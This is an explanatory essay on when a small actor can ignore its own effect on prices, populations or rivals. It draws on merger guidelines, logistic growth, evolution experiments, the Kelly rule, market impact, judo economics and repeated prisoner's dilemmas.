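A trader who holds few goods can still have important information. According to *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies*, a few producers with private knowledge may be able to shift prices through what their behaviour reveals, though this power shrinks when the economy is copied many times over. If a mining company's chief geologist sells his shares, other people may sell theirs too, even if he owned only a thousandth of the company. Constantin's small trader can therefore ignore her effect on the price only if nobody thinks she knows something they don't.

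Mean-field games extend the reasoning from prices to many other situations in which people respond to a crowd. Two groups of mathematicians and engineers developed the theory separately in the 2000s. For example, commuters might choose between a motorway and a back road, each of which slows down as more people use it. To find the exact best choice, a driver would have to predict what every other driver will do and how each would respond to her. A theorist instead imagines infinitely many drivers, guesses what fraction will take the motorway, and works out the drivers' best choices given that guess. If those choices wouldn't produce the fraction she guessed, she adjusts the guess until they do.

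Real crowds are finite, so the mean-field answer is only nearly optimal for the drivers in them. Each driver makes up 1/N of a crowd of N, but the theorist has treated that share as zero. The fraction on the motorway also varies by chance. If each of 100 drivers is equally likely to take either road, the number on the motorway will typically differ from 50 by about 5, or 5 percentage points. With 10,000 drivers the typical difference is half a point. In the simplest models, a driver could gain at most a constant times 1/√N by abandoning the mean-field answer, so a crowd a hundred times larger cuts this limit tenfold. In more complicated models the gain can shrink more slowly.

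These results assume that the drivers are alike or belong to a few types, and that each affects the others only through the average. Nobody may count for much more than 1/N of the total, so the theory in this form does not cover a haulage firm that puts a third of the lorries on the road. Travel times must also change smoothly as the average changes. Majority votes fail this last condition, because when a committee of 101 is split 50 to 50, the remaining member decides the outcome despite being only about 1 per cent of the voters.

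A commuter who follows the mean-field answer ignores only her own effect on the traffic. She still has to predict what everyone else will do, given that they have done the same calculation. If she ignored the other drivers too, she would end up in the traffic jam.

### Legal marks of size

Because s² rises smoothly, no natural size separates large sellers from small ones. Competition authorities need cut-offs anyway, and theirs are useful as rough guides.

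American officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each firm's percentage market share and add the results (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under guidelines issued in 2023, officials presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. A merger between two of seven equal firms would meet this test, leaving the index at about 1,837. If there were eight equal firms, the same merger would leave it at about 1,563, which is below the threshold.

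If firms behave as Cournot assumed, the average markup in a market, weighted by share, equals the index divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity. At an index of 1,800 and an elasticity of 2, the average markup is 9 per cent.

Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ* lists a second presumption, against mergers that give the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market and raise the index by more than 100. JD Supra gives the example of a firm with 28 per cent buying one with 2.1 per cent. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a third-quarter review, still describes the 2023 guidelines as in force.

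The European Union has separate rules for firms that are already large. Guidelines adopted in September 2026 treat a market share of 50 per cent or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). Dominance is generally unlikely below 40 per cent, but the European Commission can still find it, for example where customers depend heavily on the firm. For mergers, the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) describes five bands of market share, from "low" below 10 per cent to "very high" at 50 per cent and above. ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas que buscan impulsar campeones* (2026) reports that on 1 December the commissioner in charge, Teresa Ribera, expected to adopt a final version of the merger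 guidelines within days.

The table compares these marks with the loss from ignoring one's own effect, using the share-over-elasticity estimate of s.

| Share | Role in the rules | Loss if elasticity is 1 | Loss if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | EU draft merger bands: "low" becomes "moderate" | 1% | 0.25% |
| 30% | US: above this, a merger may be presumed illegal | 9% | 2.25% |
| 40% | EU: below this, dominance is generally unlikely | 16% | 4% |
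| 50% | EU: evidence of dominance if it lasts | 25% | 6.25% |

A growing firm should probably treat the higher marks as late warnings. If buyers have few alternatives, the firm may be losing a noticeable part of its profit long before a competition lawyer would call it dominant.

Officials and judges also chose these marks, and have changed them over time. In 2010 the American limits were an index of 2,500 and a rise of 200. Covington's *Considering judicial treatment of the 2023 merger guidelines* (2025) traces the present index limits to the 1992 guidelines and the 30 per cent mark to a 1963 Supreme Court ruling. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission left the 40 per cent mark out of its draft on dominance, then restored it after heavy criticism. None of these changes means that sellers began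 to affect prices at a different size. Officials also want to protect buyers and competition, whereas the beekeeper wants to know when she is costing herself money.

Even competition authorities do not decide by market share alone. In September 2026 an EU court upheld the Commission's ban on Booking buying eTraveli, which mainly sells flights. Booking had 60 to 70 per cent of hotel bookings made through online travel agencies, and the deal would have added less than 1 per cent to its share. Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* (2026) reports that the judges found material errors in how the Commission had calculated that increase. They still upheld the ban, partly because rivals would have lost one of the few ways of finding customers that Booking did not already dominate.

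## Falling returns as a project nears its limit

The beekeeper's honey fetched less as she brought more, but she was only choosing how much to sell in one week. A project that reinvests its gains gets bigger every year and gradually nears the limit of what its surroundings can support. Its records can show this well before anyone would call its growth slow.

### The logistic equation

Suppose a few rabbits reach an island with enough grass for 1,000. While there are only a few of them, their numbers grow at a rate of 50 per cent a year. As they multiply, each finds less to eat and raises fewer young. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst proposed a simple equation for this in the 1830s, now called the logistic equation:

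growth = r·x·(1 − x/K).

Here x is the number of rabbits, r is their growth rate without crowding, and K is the limit. The term in brackets is the fraction of the island's room still free. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth per rabbit, r·(1 − x/K), which falls in a straight line from r on an almost empty island to zero on a full one.

| Rabbits | Growth per rabbit, per year | Total growth, rabbits per year |
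|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.5% | 5 |
| 100 | 45% | 45 |
| 250 | 37.5% | 94 |
| 500 | 25% | 125 |
| 750 | 12.5% | 94 |
| 900 | 5% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from ten rabbits, the population reaches 250 after about seven years. By then, growth per rabbit has fallen by a quarter, but total growth keeps rising for another two years. The manager of a growing firm can be misled in the same way if she only counts new customers, since that number may set a record every year. She can see the decline much sooner by dividing the number of new customers by the number she already had.

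She can also use the line to estimate the limit. Between 100 and 250 rabbits, growth per rabbit falls by 7.5 percentage points, or 0.05 points for each extra rabbit. At 250 rabbits it is still 37.5%, so it should reach zero after another 750 rabbits, at a population of 1,000.

This only works if the line is straight. In some species, growth per animal rises at first, because animals in a sparse population have trouble finding mates. A dating site with very few members has a similar problem. A line through those early records would slope upwards, so it couldn't be used to estimate the limit. The limit can also change, for example when a firm starts selling in a second country.

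A population can also grow past its limit. In the logistic equation it approaches K smoothly, but *Toxin–antitoxins and sigma factors may optimize the fitness of free-living bacteria* recounts that Thomas Malthus, whose 1798 essay inspired Verhulst, thought populations typically outgrow their food supply and then shrink. A delay is enough to cause this. If each year's growth rate depends on how crowded the island was a year earlier, a population that starts at 100 climbs to about 1,065 before it falls. A firm that bases this year's hiring on last year's sales can overshoot for the same reason.

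### Living off the growth

Suppose the island's owner wants to sell rabbits every year without running down the stock. The most she can take is the total growth, r·x − r·x²/K. This is highest when r − 2·r·x/K is zero, which gives

x = K/2.

She should therefore let the population reach 500 and then take 125 a year. If she waited until there were 900, she could take only 45.

The same calculation shows how much one more rabbit adds. At 250, the average rabbit adds 0.375 rabbits a year, but an extra one adds only 0.25, because it also eats grass that the others would have eaten. An owner with a limited horizon should use this lower figure to work out whether another unit will pay for itself in time. If she could earn 5 per cent a year by selling the extra rabbits and investing the money, she should stop expanding when an extra rabbit adds only 0.05 rabbits a year, which happens at 450 rabbits.

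Taking exactly 125 rabbits every year is risky. If a bad winter leaves 450, the population grows by only about 124, so it shrinks after the harvest, and the next year's growth is smaller still. Taking a quarter of the rabbits each year is safer. At 500 this gives the same 125, but at 450 it gives about 112, so the population recovers.

Stopping at half the limit is right only for an owner whose income comes from the growth itself, such as a fish farmer. A dentist earns fees from every existing patient, so she may want to fill her practice completely even though it will then stop growing.

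### r-selection and K-selection

Constantin's species example uses a distinction that the ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson drew in *The Theory of Island Biogeography* (1967). When storms or droughts keep a population far below K, the bracket in the logistic equation is close to 1 and raising K would barely change it, so natural selection favours a higher r (r-selection). Near K, the bracket is close to zero, so a higher r makes little difference and selection favours animals that can still reproduce in a crowd (K-selection).

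Eric Pianka expanded the idea in 1970 into two lists of traits. *Environment-dependent pleiotropic effects of mutations on the maximum growth rate r* lists the usual r-selected traits, including small bodies, early maturity and many offspring, few of which live to adulthood. K-selected species were supposed to be large, to mature slowly and to breed many times.

The lists do not follow from the equation. One example, discussed in *Ecological determinants of life-history evolution* (Mueller, 1991), is the prediction that crowded animals should breed repeatedly over a long life. Suppose two females face the same risks of dying and each leave two surviving young, one female early in life and the other late. Over any fixed period the early breeder's line leaves more descendants, so early breeding can spread even where the total population has stopped growing. Crowding can also favour larger or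 smaller bodies, depending on how the animal lives.

In 2002, David Reznick, Michael Bryant and Farrah Bashey reviewed the theory's history. It had dominated the study of life histories through the 1970s, but by the early 1980s a biologist who proposed to test it would have seemed naive. Models based on the ages at which animals die had replaced it. In these models, animals do better to breed early if predators mostly kill adults. If predators mostly kill the young, animals can do better to spread breeding over several years, so that one bad year does not kill all their offspring. Reznick and his colleagues still thought crowding could matter. In their own research on guppies in Trinidad, predators killed some fish and left more food for the survivors, so mortality alone could not explain how the guppies had evolved.

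Constantin's advice for a species far below its limit holds up fairly well against this criticism, since a higher r does help there. The reverse advice, to become slow and careful once the habitat is full, has much less support. The right strategy also depends on what is likely to kill the species, or the project, and at what stage.

### What crowding did to fruit flies

The early field tests of the theory compared wild populations that might have differed in many ways besides crowding. In 1978 Mueller began a controlled test with fruit flies from a single source. He kept three populations at 50 breeding adults each, with plenty of room for adults and larvae, and others at about 1,000 adults, where both were severely crowded. After eight generations, he and Francisco Ayala measured how fast each population grew when it started with 10, 750 or 1,000 adults. The crowded populations grew faster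 than the uncrowded ones when started with 750 or 1,000 adults, but slower when started with 10.

The two groups also differed in breeding age, with the uncrowded flies breeding at three to six days old and the crowded ones able to breed throughout their lives. In populations of 50, harmful mutations can spread to every member by chance, which might have explained the uncrowded flies' poor growth in a crowd. After about 200 generations, Mueller and his colleagues therefore moved some of the uncrowded flies into crowded cultures. Within 25 generations their growth had improved at high density and worsened at low density, compared with flies that stayed behind. Chance mutations could not easily produce that reversal. The trade-off is not universal, however. In their 1981 paper, Mueller and Ayala found no sign of it among 25 other fly populations, each bred to carry a different version of one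 chromosome from the wild.

Mueller's crowded flies seem to have become less efficient with food, whereas MacArthur and Wilson had expected crowding to favour animals that turn food into offspring efficiently. The crowded flies' larvae ate faster, and in contests for food against a standard strain they scored 1.14, compared with 0.72 for larvae from the uncrowded populations. But they needed more food to reach the next stage of life. Mueller suggests that they spent more energy on activity and that food passed through them too quickly to be fully digested.

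Other flies have responded differently. *Adaptation to larval crowding in Drosophila ananassae* reports that crowded populations of a related species came to need less food, which is closer to what MacArthur and Wilson had in mind. It also notes that an earlier set of crowded populations of Mueller's species showed no change in the proxies used for r and K.

Larvae in a shared culture may eat fast because their neighbours will eat any food they leave for later.

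### Bacteria in droplets

In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) directly tested the effect of sharing, using *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium found in cheese and buttermilk. Some of its strains grow fast but waste sugar, while others grow slowly and produce more cells from the same amount. In a shaken flask, all the cells draw on one pool of sugar. The experimenters instead mixed the liquid with oil to make millions of tiny droplets. Most droplets that held any cells held just one, which multiplied until the sugar in its droplet ran out. They then broke the droplets, mixed the cells and put a diluted sample into new droplets, repeating the cycle many times.

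Fast, wasteful cells outcompete others in shared liquid, but the experimenters obtained slower strains with higher yields by growing cells in droplets. The mutations changed how the cells took in glucose and shifted them to a more efficient form of fermentation.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a fast cell doubles every half hour and a slow one every hour, but a new fast cell takes twice as much sugar to make. A flask starts with equal numbers of both, and has enough sugar to make 1,000 slow cells for each starting pair of one fast and one slow cell. By the time the sugar runs out, each pair has produced about 488 fast cells and 22 slow ones. If each starting cell instead gets half of that sugar in its own droplet, the fast one produces 250 cells and the slow one 500. Slow cells then make up two-thirds of the total, which is 750 instead of 510.

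The limit is the same size in both cases, so whether a cell should hold back also depends on who bears the depletion. A slow cell in the flask leaves sugar for its rivals, while one in a droplet leaves it for its own descendants. Similarly, suppose landing one more tonne of fish today reduces a lake's future catch by two tonnes. A sole owner should leave the fish in the water. But if ten equal crews share the lake, the crew that lands the fish gains the whole tonne and bears only a tenth of the future loss, 0.2 tonnes, so it does better to take the fish unless the crews can agree on a limit.

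Restraint benefits a private owner only if she has time to use what she saves. Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016), in *Public goods and metabolic strategies*, point out that if experimenters broke the droplets before the slowest cells had finished growing, speed would matter again. They also note that natural resources are rarely wholly private or wholly shared. A long history of fast growth need not prevent a change. When biologists later used the droplet method on *E. coli*, strains that had evolved in shared flasks for 60,000 generations could still evolve higher yields.

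### Finding the limit in noisy records

Saturation is harder to spot in practice than in the rabbit table, because real growth varies from year to year for many other reasons. The rabbits' yearly growth falls from 45 per cent at 100 rabbits to 37.5 per cent at 250. If weather moved that growth up or down by about 20 percentage points, an observer would need nearly 60 years of records at each size to distinguish the drop reliably from chance. If weather moved it by only 5 points, about four years at each size would be enough.

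In 2006, Barry Brook and Corey Bradshaw used long-term counts of 1,198 species to compare models in which crowding affects population growth with models in which it does not. A model with crowding fitted best for about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the species, depending on the statistical method. Traditional significance tests, in which no crowding is the default assumption, detected it in only about a third to a half. Evidence of crowding was also stronger for species with more generations of data. A project with a few years of data may therefore find no clear sign of a limit even when it is approaching one.

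Counting errors can create a false sign of crowding. Suppose an island has exactly 100 rabbits every year, and a ranger counts 110 one year and 100 the next. The population seems to have shrunk by 9 per cent after a high count. If she counts 90 and then 100, it seems to have grown by 11 per cent after a low one. On a graph, these errors look like growth that slows as numbers rise. She can avoid this by measuring births and deaths separately instead of subtracting one count from the next.

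Another difficulty is that a growing project's size and age increase together. If each new customer costs more to win than last year's did, the market may be filling up, or the advertising may have become stale. A firm can tell which by comparing towns. If the same advertisements still work well in a town it entered last month but do badly where it already serves a third of households, saturation is more likely.

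### The Kelly rule

A project with plenty of room to grow can also slow its growth by committing too much, because losses compound just as gains do. A gambler who loses half her money needs to double what remains to get back to where she started.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the best stake in 1956. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds and has a 55 per cent chance of winning each time. If she stakes a fraction f of her money, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many bets, the average growth rate per bet is

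0.55·ln(1 + f) + 0.45·ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.55/(1 + f) equals 0.45/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.10. At even odds, the best stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The table shows what happens to the gambler's money if she wins 550 of 1,000 bets.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Money after 1,000 bets, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 43 |
| 10% | 0.50% | 150 |
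| 15% | 0.37% | 42 |
| 20% | about zero | 0.87 |
| 30% | −1.6% | about one ten-millionth |

If she stakes 20 per cent, she still gains 2 per cent per bet on average. Over 1,000 bets, that compounds to an average outcome of about 400 million times her starting money. Nearly all of that average comes from a few extremely lucky runs, and the typical gambler ends up slightly poorer than she began.

The rule assumes that the gambler knows the odds, can stake any fraction of her money, and reinvests everything over a long series of bets. It also assumes that the odds stay the same however much she stakes, which is a form of the negligibility assumption. An error about the odds can be expensive. If her true chance of winning is 52.5 per cent, the best stake is 5 per cent, and staking 10 per cent gives her no growth. For this reason, many gamblers and investors stake half the Kelly amount, which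 in the example still gives three-quarters of the growth.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected in the 1970s that maximising growth is not the same as maximising utility, meaning how much the final result is worth to the person. He accepted that a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction, if both play for long enough. But she may still have reason to prefer a different stake, because the rare cases where it would have left her richer may matter a great deal to her.

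The Kelly stake is best for someone who values every doubling of her money equally. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time, despite almost certain ruin, because this gives the highest average wealth. Someone more cautious than either, whose utility is −1/wealth, should stake about 5 per cent. These stakes are the same whether 10 bets remain or 10,000, so a long horizon does not make the Kelly stake best for everyone.

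How much risk a charity should take may depend on its share of the work. If it treats a tiny fraction of the people with a disease, it might reasonably value each extra patient equally, and so take more risk than the Kelly criterion implies. A charity that runs the country's only blood bank should probably be much more careful.

The best strategy also depends on whether the same bad luck hits everyone at once. In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Steiner, Robson and Larry Samuelson (2022) model a large population trying to grow its total wealth as fast as possible. A version of the Kelly rule is best for the group if everyone's fortunes depend on the same event, but the group should maximise the average return if each person's luck is independent.

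Suppose 10,000 gamblers start with one dollar each and, in every round, stake all their money on separate double-or-nothing bets with a 55 per cent chance of winning. After ten rounds, about 25 of them have $1,024 each and the rest have nothing, so the group has roughly 2.6 times its original money. If they had all bet on the same coin, they would almost certainly have lost everything by then. The group's money grows quickly with separate bets only because a few winners make up for everyone else's losses. Steiner and colleagues show that in their model nearly all the wealth ends up with a fraction of people that shrinks towards zero. Their model assumes an infinite population, whereas 10,000 gamblers would probably all be broke within 20 rounds. A foundation that funds hundreds of unrelated small projects can perhaps tell each to take big risks, but the people running a project may not want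 to gamble with their own jobs.

### When the stake moves the price

An investor can't increase her stake indefinitely without changing the odds, because her own buying pushes up the price. Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by 0.2 per cent more than the market has allowed for. Its price typically moves by 2 per cent a day (its daily volatility), and investors trade $100 million of it each day. A common estimate of the cost of trading, per dollar traded, is

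volatility × √(fraction of the day's volume).

If she trades a fraction q of the volume, her profit as a fraction of that volume is q·(0.002 − 0.02·√q). This is highest when 0.002 = 0.03·√q, so q is about 0.44 per cent.

| Amount traded | Cost per dollar | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.06% | $137 |
| $250,000 | 0.10% | $250 |
| $444,000 | 0.13% | $296 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.20% | $0 |
| $2,000,000 | 0.28% | −$1,657 |

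At the most profitable trade size, the cost equals two-thirds of her edge. Investors use "capacity" to mean the amount a strategy can usefully handle, and under this formula it is proportional to the square of the edge. If other traders discover her idea and her edge halves, her most profitable trade shrinks to a quarter of its former size and her profit falls to an eighth.

Small trades also cost more under the square-root rule than under the beekeeper's straight line. A $10,000 trade, or 0.01 per cent of the day's volume, costs 0.02 per cent, a tenth of the trader's edge. If the cost rose in a straight line to the same 0.2 per cent at $1 million, the $10,000 trade would cost a hundredth of the edge. Constantin's small trader may therefore need to be very small before she can ignore her effect on the price.

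Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the square-root law on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Earlier researchers had mostly used data from particular hedge funds, but the exchange supplied records of every order in every stock from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers so that individual trading desks could be followed. Large investors usually split a big order into many small ones, so Sato and Kanazawa treated a desk's consecutive purchases or consecutive sales of a stock as one order and measured how far the price moved during each.

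They fitted a curve in which the price change is proportional to the size of the order raised to some power. A power of 1 would give a straight line, and a power of 0.5 gives a square root. Across 2,299 sets of stock data (a stock counts twice if it appears both before and after a change in the trading system), the average power was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. They then simulated trading with a true power of exactly 0.5 and also got an average of 0.489, with nearly as much variation, so chance could explain most of the differences between stocks. Among 1,293 active traders the average was 0.493, though individual estimates varied more.

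This is strong evidence for the shape of the curve in Tokyo, but weaker evidence for what a given trade will cost. Investors often buy when they expect a price to rise, so some of the movement might have happened without their trades. Sato and Kanazawa also expect the curve to be a straight line for very small trades, in which case the formula may overstate the cost of the $10,000 trade.

The trader's best size also depends on the height of the curve. The formula above multiplies volatility by the square root of the fraction traded, but the Tokyo estimates include an extra factor, which averages 0.842 across stocks and 1.501 across traders. The best size would be about 0.63 per cent of daily volume with a factor of 0.842, and about 0.20 per cent with 1.501.

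Whether risk or market impact limits the trader depends on how much capital she has. When returns are small, the Kelly stake is roughly the edge divided by the square of the volatility, here 0.002/0.0004, or five times her capital, most of it borrowed. If she has $10,000, market impact reduces her best trade from $50,000 to about $36,000, so risk is still the main limit. If she has $10 million, the Kelly stake would be $50 million, half the day's trading volume, but impact limits her to about $437,000. Her best trade grows only about 12-fold when her capital grows 1,000-fold, so most of the extra money has to go into other shares or strategies.

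## When others react to what you do

As a rabbit population nears the limit its grass can support, each rabbit finds less to eat, no matter which rabbits ate the rest. A business rival, however, can notice which firm is taking her customers and act against that firm alone, even when the firm's effect on the whole market is tiny.

The beekeeper's calculation assumed that the other sellers bring the same amount whatever she does. Suppose she is just starting out and brings 20 jars a week. Each jar lowers the price by 1 cent, so she lowers it by 20 cents. If a large seller at the next stall brings 400 extra jars to drive her away, the price falls by another $4, twenty times as much. She would have thought she was too small to worry about the price if she had considered only her own effect on it.

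The large seller also gets $4 less for every jar he would have sold anyway, so he may prefer to put up with her. A small firm can influence that choice.

### Judo economics

*Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars* (Gelman and Salop, 1982) models how a newcomer can use a rival's size against it. In a simplified version, an established firm has 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to $200 for something that costs $100 to supply. The firm charges $200 and earns $10,000. A newcomer with the same costs then offers a lower price, p, and commits to serving no more than k buyers. Buyers prefer the established firm when prices are equal, so if it matches p, the newcomer sells nothing.

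If the established firm leaves the newcomer alone, it keeps 100 − k buyers and earns $100 from each. If it matches, it keeps all 100 buyers but earns only p − 100 from each. It therefore tolerates the newcomer as long as

p − 100 ≤ 100 − k.

The newcomer earns p − 100 from each of its k buyers, so without a fight its profit is at most k·(100 − k).

| Buyers served | Highest price the established firm will tolerate | Newcomer's profit |
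|---|---|---|
| 10 | $190 | $900 |
| 30 | $170 | $2,100 |
| 50 | $150 | $2,500 |
| 70 | $130 | $2,100 |
| 90 | $110 | $900 |

A newcomer with 50 buyers at $150 is making as much profit as it can. If it takes on a 51st at the same price, the established firm would earn $4,900 by leaving it alone and $5,000 by matching its price. The established firm therefore matches, and the newcomer's profit drops from $2,500 to nothing. The newcomer can grow past half the market only by cutting its price so far that its total profit falls. A much smaller newcomer can also provoke the established firm into matching its price. At $190, 11 buyers are enough.

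The beekeeper's loss from ignoring her own effect rose smoothly as she grew. Here the established firm keeps charging $200 while the newcomer grows from one buyer to 50, so the newcomer gets no warning of a fight and has to work out in advance what its rival would gain from one. In Gelman and Salop's fuller model, the established firm may lower its price a little as the newcomer grows, depending on which buyers the newcomer serves, but it still switches suddenly to matching the newcomer's price once the newcomer passes a certain size.

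The strategy works only if the rival believes the newcomer will stay small. A promise may not be enough, because a firm can sometimes add capacity secretly or buy in extra supplies. Gelman and Salop suggest that a product with limited appeal can be more convincing, because redesigning it would take new equipment or a new advertising campaign. A hostel with only shared bathrooms, for example, can't easily compete for business travellers.

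The established firm must also be unable to cut its price for the newcomer's likely customers alone. If it can identify them, it can match the newcomer's offer without losing revenue on its other sales. Gelman and Salop observe that airlines generally matched each other's restricted fares after deregulation, because the restrictions showed which passengers a discount was for. This may partly explain what happened to People Express, since the big carriers could discount seats for early bookers without cutting their other fares, although People Express was also no longer small by 1986.

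Other airline cases give the model mixed support. In 1978 TWA wanted to cut its coach fare between Chicago and Los Angeles, for which it needed a regulator's approval. It also planned to offer far fewer seats on the route, and argued that its rivals would therefore gain passengers. Continental, whose routes were unusual, expected to lose passengers and said it would have to match the fare. In the winter of 1981–82 Continental cut its own fare for one-stop flights across the country. It had a small share of the market, and a spokesman pointed out that its limited capacity made retaliation not worthwhile for its rivals. They matched the fare anyway, even on their non-stop flights. Gelman and Salop report this as a violation of their model.

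The established firm in the model also keeps its price above the newcomer's. But Somogyi, Vergote and Virag cite ample evidence in *Price competition with capacity uncertainty* that large firms often charge much less than small ones with limited capacity. They argue that this can happen when firms don't know each other's capacity limits. A small firm that relies on its rival's tolerance should therefore make its own limit easy to see.

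### Looking small or looking tough

Staying small is not always the best way to handle a rival. In *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) considered how much a firm should invest when rivals will see the investment before responding. The right amount depends on whether the investment would make the firm a tougher competitor, and whether rivals meet toughness by fighting harder or by backing off.

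When a business cuts its costs, rivals that compete on price usually cut their prices. Suppose each of two bakeries sells 100 cakes a week, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price and plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. If a cake costs $20 to make, both charge about $46.67 and earn about $1,422 a week. A better oven would cut one bakery's cost to $10 a cake and add about $583 a week to its profit if the rival kept its price the same. But the rival expects the bakery to charge less, so it cuts its own price by $1.33, and the gain is only about $541. An oven that costs $560 a week would therefore lose money, though it would look worth buying to an owner who ignored her rival's response.

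Farmers deciding how much to plant are in the opposite position. When one visibly prepares a larger field, the other expects a lower price at harvest and does better by planting less, which makes the larger field worth more than it seems.

| | Rivals fight harder against a tough firm | Rivals back off from a tough firm |
|---|---|---|
| Investment makes the firm tougher | Invest less and look harmless ("puppy dog") | Invest more and look strong ("top dog") |
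| Investment makes the firm softer | Invest more and look content ("fat cat") | Invest less and stay keen ("lean and hungry") |

An investment can make a firm compete less aggressively if it secures customers whom rivals can't reach. The firm then loses more by cutting its price, because those customers would have paid the old one. In notes on the article, Rasmusen (2001) points out that its advertising example depends on this, although the article does not state it.

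The table applies to a firm that expects to share the market. A firm that wants to keep rivals out should look tough in every case, because rivals stay away when they expect to lose money. A growing project may therefore want to look harmless to the firms already in its market and tough to those thinking of entering.

### Fights and races

Several commenters on Constantin's essay pointed out that chess players have to respond to each other from the opening. One added that even in the endgame, players don't rely on calculation alone. They often judge a position by general advantages, such as a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, because there are too many possible continuations to calculate.

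Another commenter suggested that the number of players matters more, since a two-player game is like a fight and a four-player game is like a race. The scoring partly supports this. With four players, gaining a point puts you further ahead of all three opponents. Making one opponent lose a point puts you further ahead of only that opponent, and helps the other two as much as it helps you. With two players, both moves improve your lead by the same amount.

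A game for two can become a race. In one line of the King's Indian Defence, a chess opening, pawns block the centre while White attacks on one side of the board and Black on the other, and a player who spends too many moves on defence usually loses. A game for four can become a fight if players form alliances, or if only two of them can still win near the end. A player who is clearly ahead may also face three opponents who all gain by stopping her.

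The main question is whether opponents choose their moves in response to yours. The number of players is a rough guide. When there are many, each has less reason to attack you, because the attacker bears the whole burden while the others share the benefit. This protection weakens once you become the leader.

A player can sometimes cope with an opponent's replies without predicting them. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against any opponent. Serious poker players also learn a balanced strategy that is hard to exploit, and depart from it when they know an opponent's habits. Such a strategy can look like one of Constantin's general rules, but its designer has to consider the opponent's possible replies first.

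### Dealing with the same people

Constantin advises being trustworthy with people you will meet again. When many encounters are still to come, the immediate effect of your next move is tiny compared with its long-run effects on your reputation and habits. Constantin calls this a big world, and she explained in reply to readers that she meant big in time. Several had been puzzled because they thought a circle of familiar people was a small world, and her reasoning might even seem to recommend cheating in a world with so many people that you rarely meet anyone twice.

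The readers are right about relative size. The negligibility assumption fails in such a circle because people will treat you differently after a betrayal, and this feedback is a large part of why honesty benefits you. Only the time horizon is big. Constantin's advice still holds, but it depends on other people reacting, whereas her advice to a small trader depends on nobody reacting. A tourist who will never return to a shop needs some other reason to be honest, such as ethics, the law or the habits that Constantin mentions.

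Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to calculate how long the horizon must be. Two traders each choose to deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gets R = 3, and if both cheat, each gets P = 1. Someone who cheats an honest partner gets T = 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. After each deal, the two deal again with probability δ. Suppose each is honest until the other cheats, and always cheats after that.

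A trader who stays honest can expect a total of R/(1 − δ). If she cheats now, she gets T once and can then expect δ·P/(1 − δ) from the later deals. Honesty is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

She gains 2 now by cheating but loses 2 in every later deal, so cheating leaves her no better off if she can expect at least one more deal. When δ is 1/2, she can expect exactly one.

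The required δ is higher if cheating is harder to detect or more tempting. If the partner takes one extra round to notice, the cheater collects 5 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71. If a growing trader handles larger sums and could get 9 instead of 5 by cheating, with the other payoffs unchanged, δ must be at least 0.75. Even a high δ doesn't guarantee lasting honesty, because two traders who each expect the other to cheat will do best by cheating, however often they meet.

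### A known last round

If the same traders know they will deal exactly eight times, both will cheat in the eighth deal because there are no later deals to protect. Since they will cheat then whatever happened before, honesty in the seventh deal gains them nothing, so they cheat in that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, so they cheat from the first.

This complicates the advice to set a closing date. A foundation that writes one into its charter can plan when to spend, but its partners also learn when they will no longer need its goodwill. If the argument above described people accurately, the partners would stop cooperating at once.

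People do not behave like this, at least at first. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University. Pairs of students played a game of four or eight rounds and knew the number in advance. Each student then got a new partner and played again, for 20 or 30 games in all. In every version, a player got 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected (in effect, cheated). In the "easy" version, someone who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" version these payoffs were 87 and 5, so defection was more tempting and cooperation riskier.

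The experimenters expected cooperation to depend on how sure a player had to be of her partner's cooperation to make her own worthwhile. They compared defecting throughout with cooperating until the partner defects. In the easy game of eight rounds, if the partner also starts by cooperating, a player earns 8 × 51 = 408 points by cooperating and 63 + 7 × 39 = 336 by defecting throughout, a difference of 72. If the partner always defects, cooperating in the first round loses her 17 points. She should therefore cooperate if she thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(17 + 72), or about 19 per cent. The table compares this figure with what the students did in each version.

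| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round, games 1–15 | Cooperation in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

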